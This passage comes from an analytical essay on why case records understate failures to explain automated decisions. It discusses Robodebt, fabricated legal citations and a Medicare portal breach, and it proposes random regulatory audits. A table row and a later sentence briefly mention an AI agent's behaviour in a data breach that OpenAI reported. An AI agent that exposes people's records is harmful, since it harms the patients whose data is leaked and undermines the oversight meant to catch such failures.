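| Dun & Bradstreet | Not on the known facts | Yes, how the firm used the customer's data | No, she sought them in court |
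| Ayinde | No, anyone could check whether the cases existed | Possibly, the source of the citations | Yes, before filing |
| Medicare portal | Not settled, for the agent's behaviour | Yes, news of the breach from August to September | Yes, until August |

Opaque technology may prevent people from explaining themselves more often than these cases indicate. Investigators find withheld reasons in documents, such as those written by the lawyers advising on Robodebt. No such document exists when the reasons cannot be known. A patient who asks why software classified him as ill, and is told that nobody can say, has no memo to request and probably cannot sue.

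A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose that, of 100 unexplained decisions, 50 have reasons that someone is withholding and 50 have reasons that no one can know. If inquiries and courts expose one in five of the withheld reasons, but only one in 25 of the unknowable ones leads to a case, the record will contain ten cases of secrecy and two of opacity. Someone who read all twelve would conclude that secrecy is five times as common as opacity, when the two are equally common.

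Chance also affects which failures come to light, and nobody can count those that go unnoticed. The council's solicitor happened to look up the five citations. The same barrister had put other non-existent cases before a different court, and these emerged after another barrister took her place at the hearing. The Austrian customer was unusually persistent. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

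Case records are even less informative about success. If an overseer understands her system, rejects a wrong output and explains her decision to the person affected, there is nothing to investigate. A patient whose diagnosis is correct seldom complains, even if his doctor could not have given a reason for it. So these cases can show that a certain kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often or whether automation has made it more common. Measuring the effect of automation would also require knowing how often officials, credit managers and lawyers failed to explain themselves before they had the software.

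Random checks by a regulator could reveal more than another royal commission about how many automated decisions lack a true explanation. The regulator would choose decisions at random, including those nobody had complained about, ask the responsible person for the reasons for each one, and then test the system to see whether the answer was true. If it checked 100 decisions and found a true explanation for every one, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all such decisions lacked one. If ten lacked one, it could estimate the proportion at about 10 per cent.
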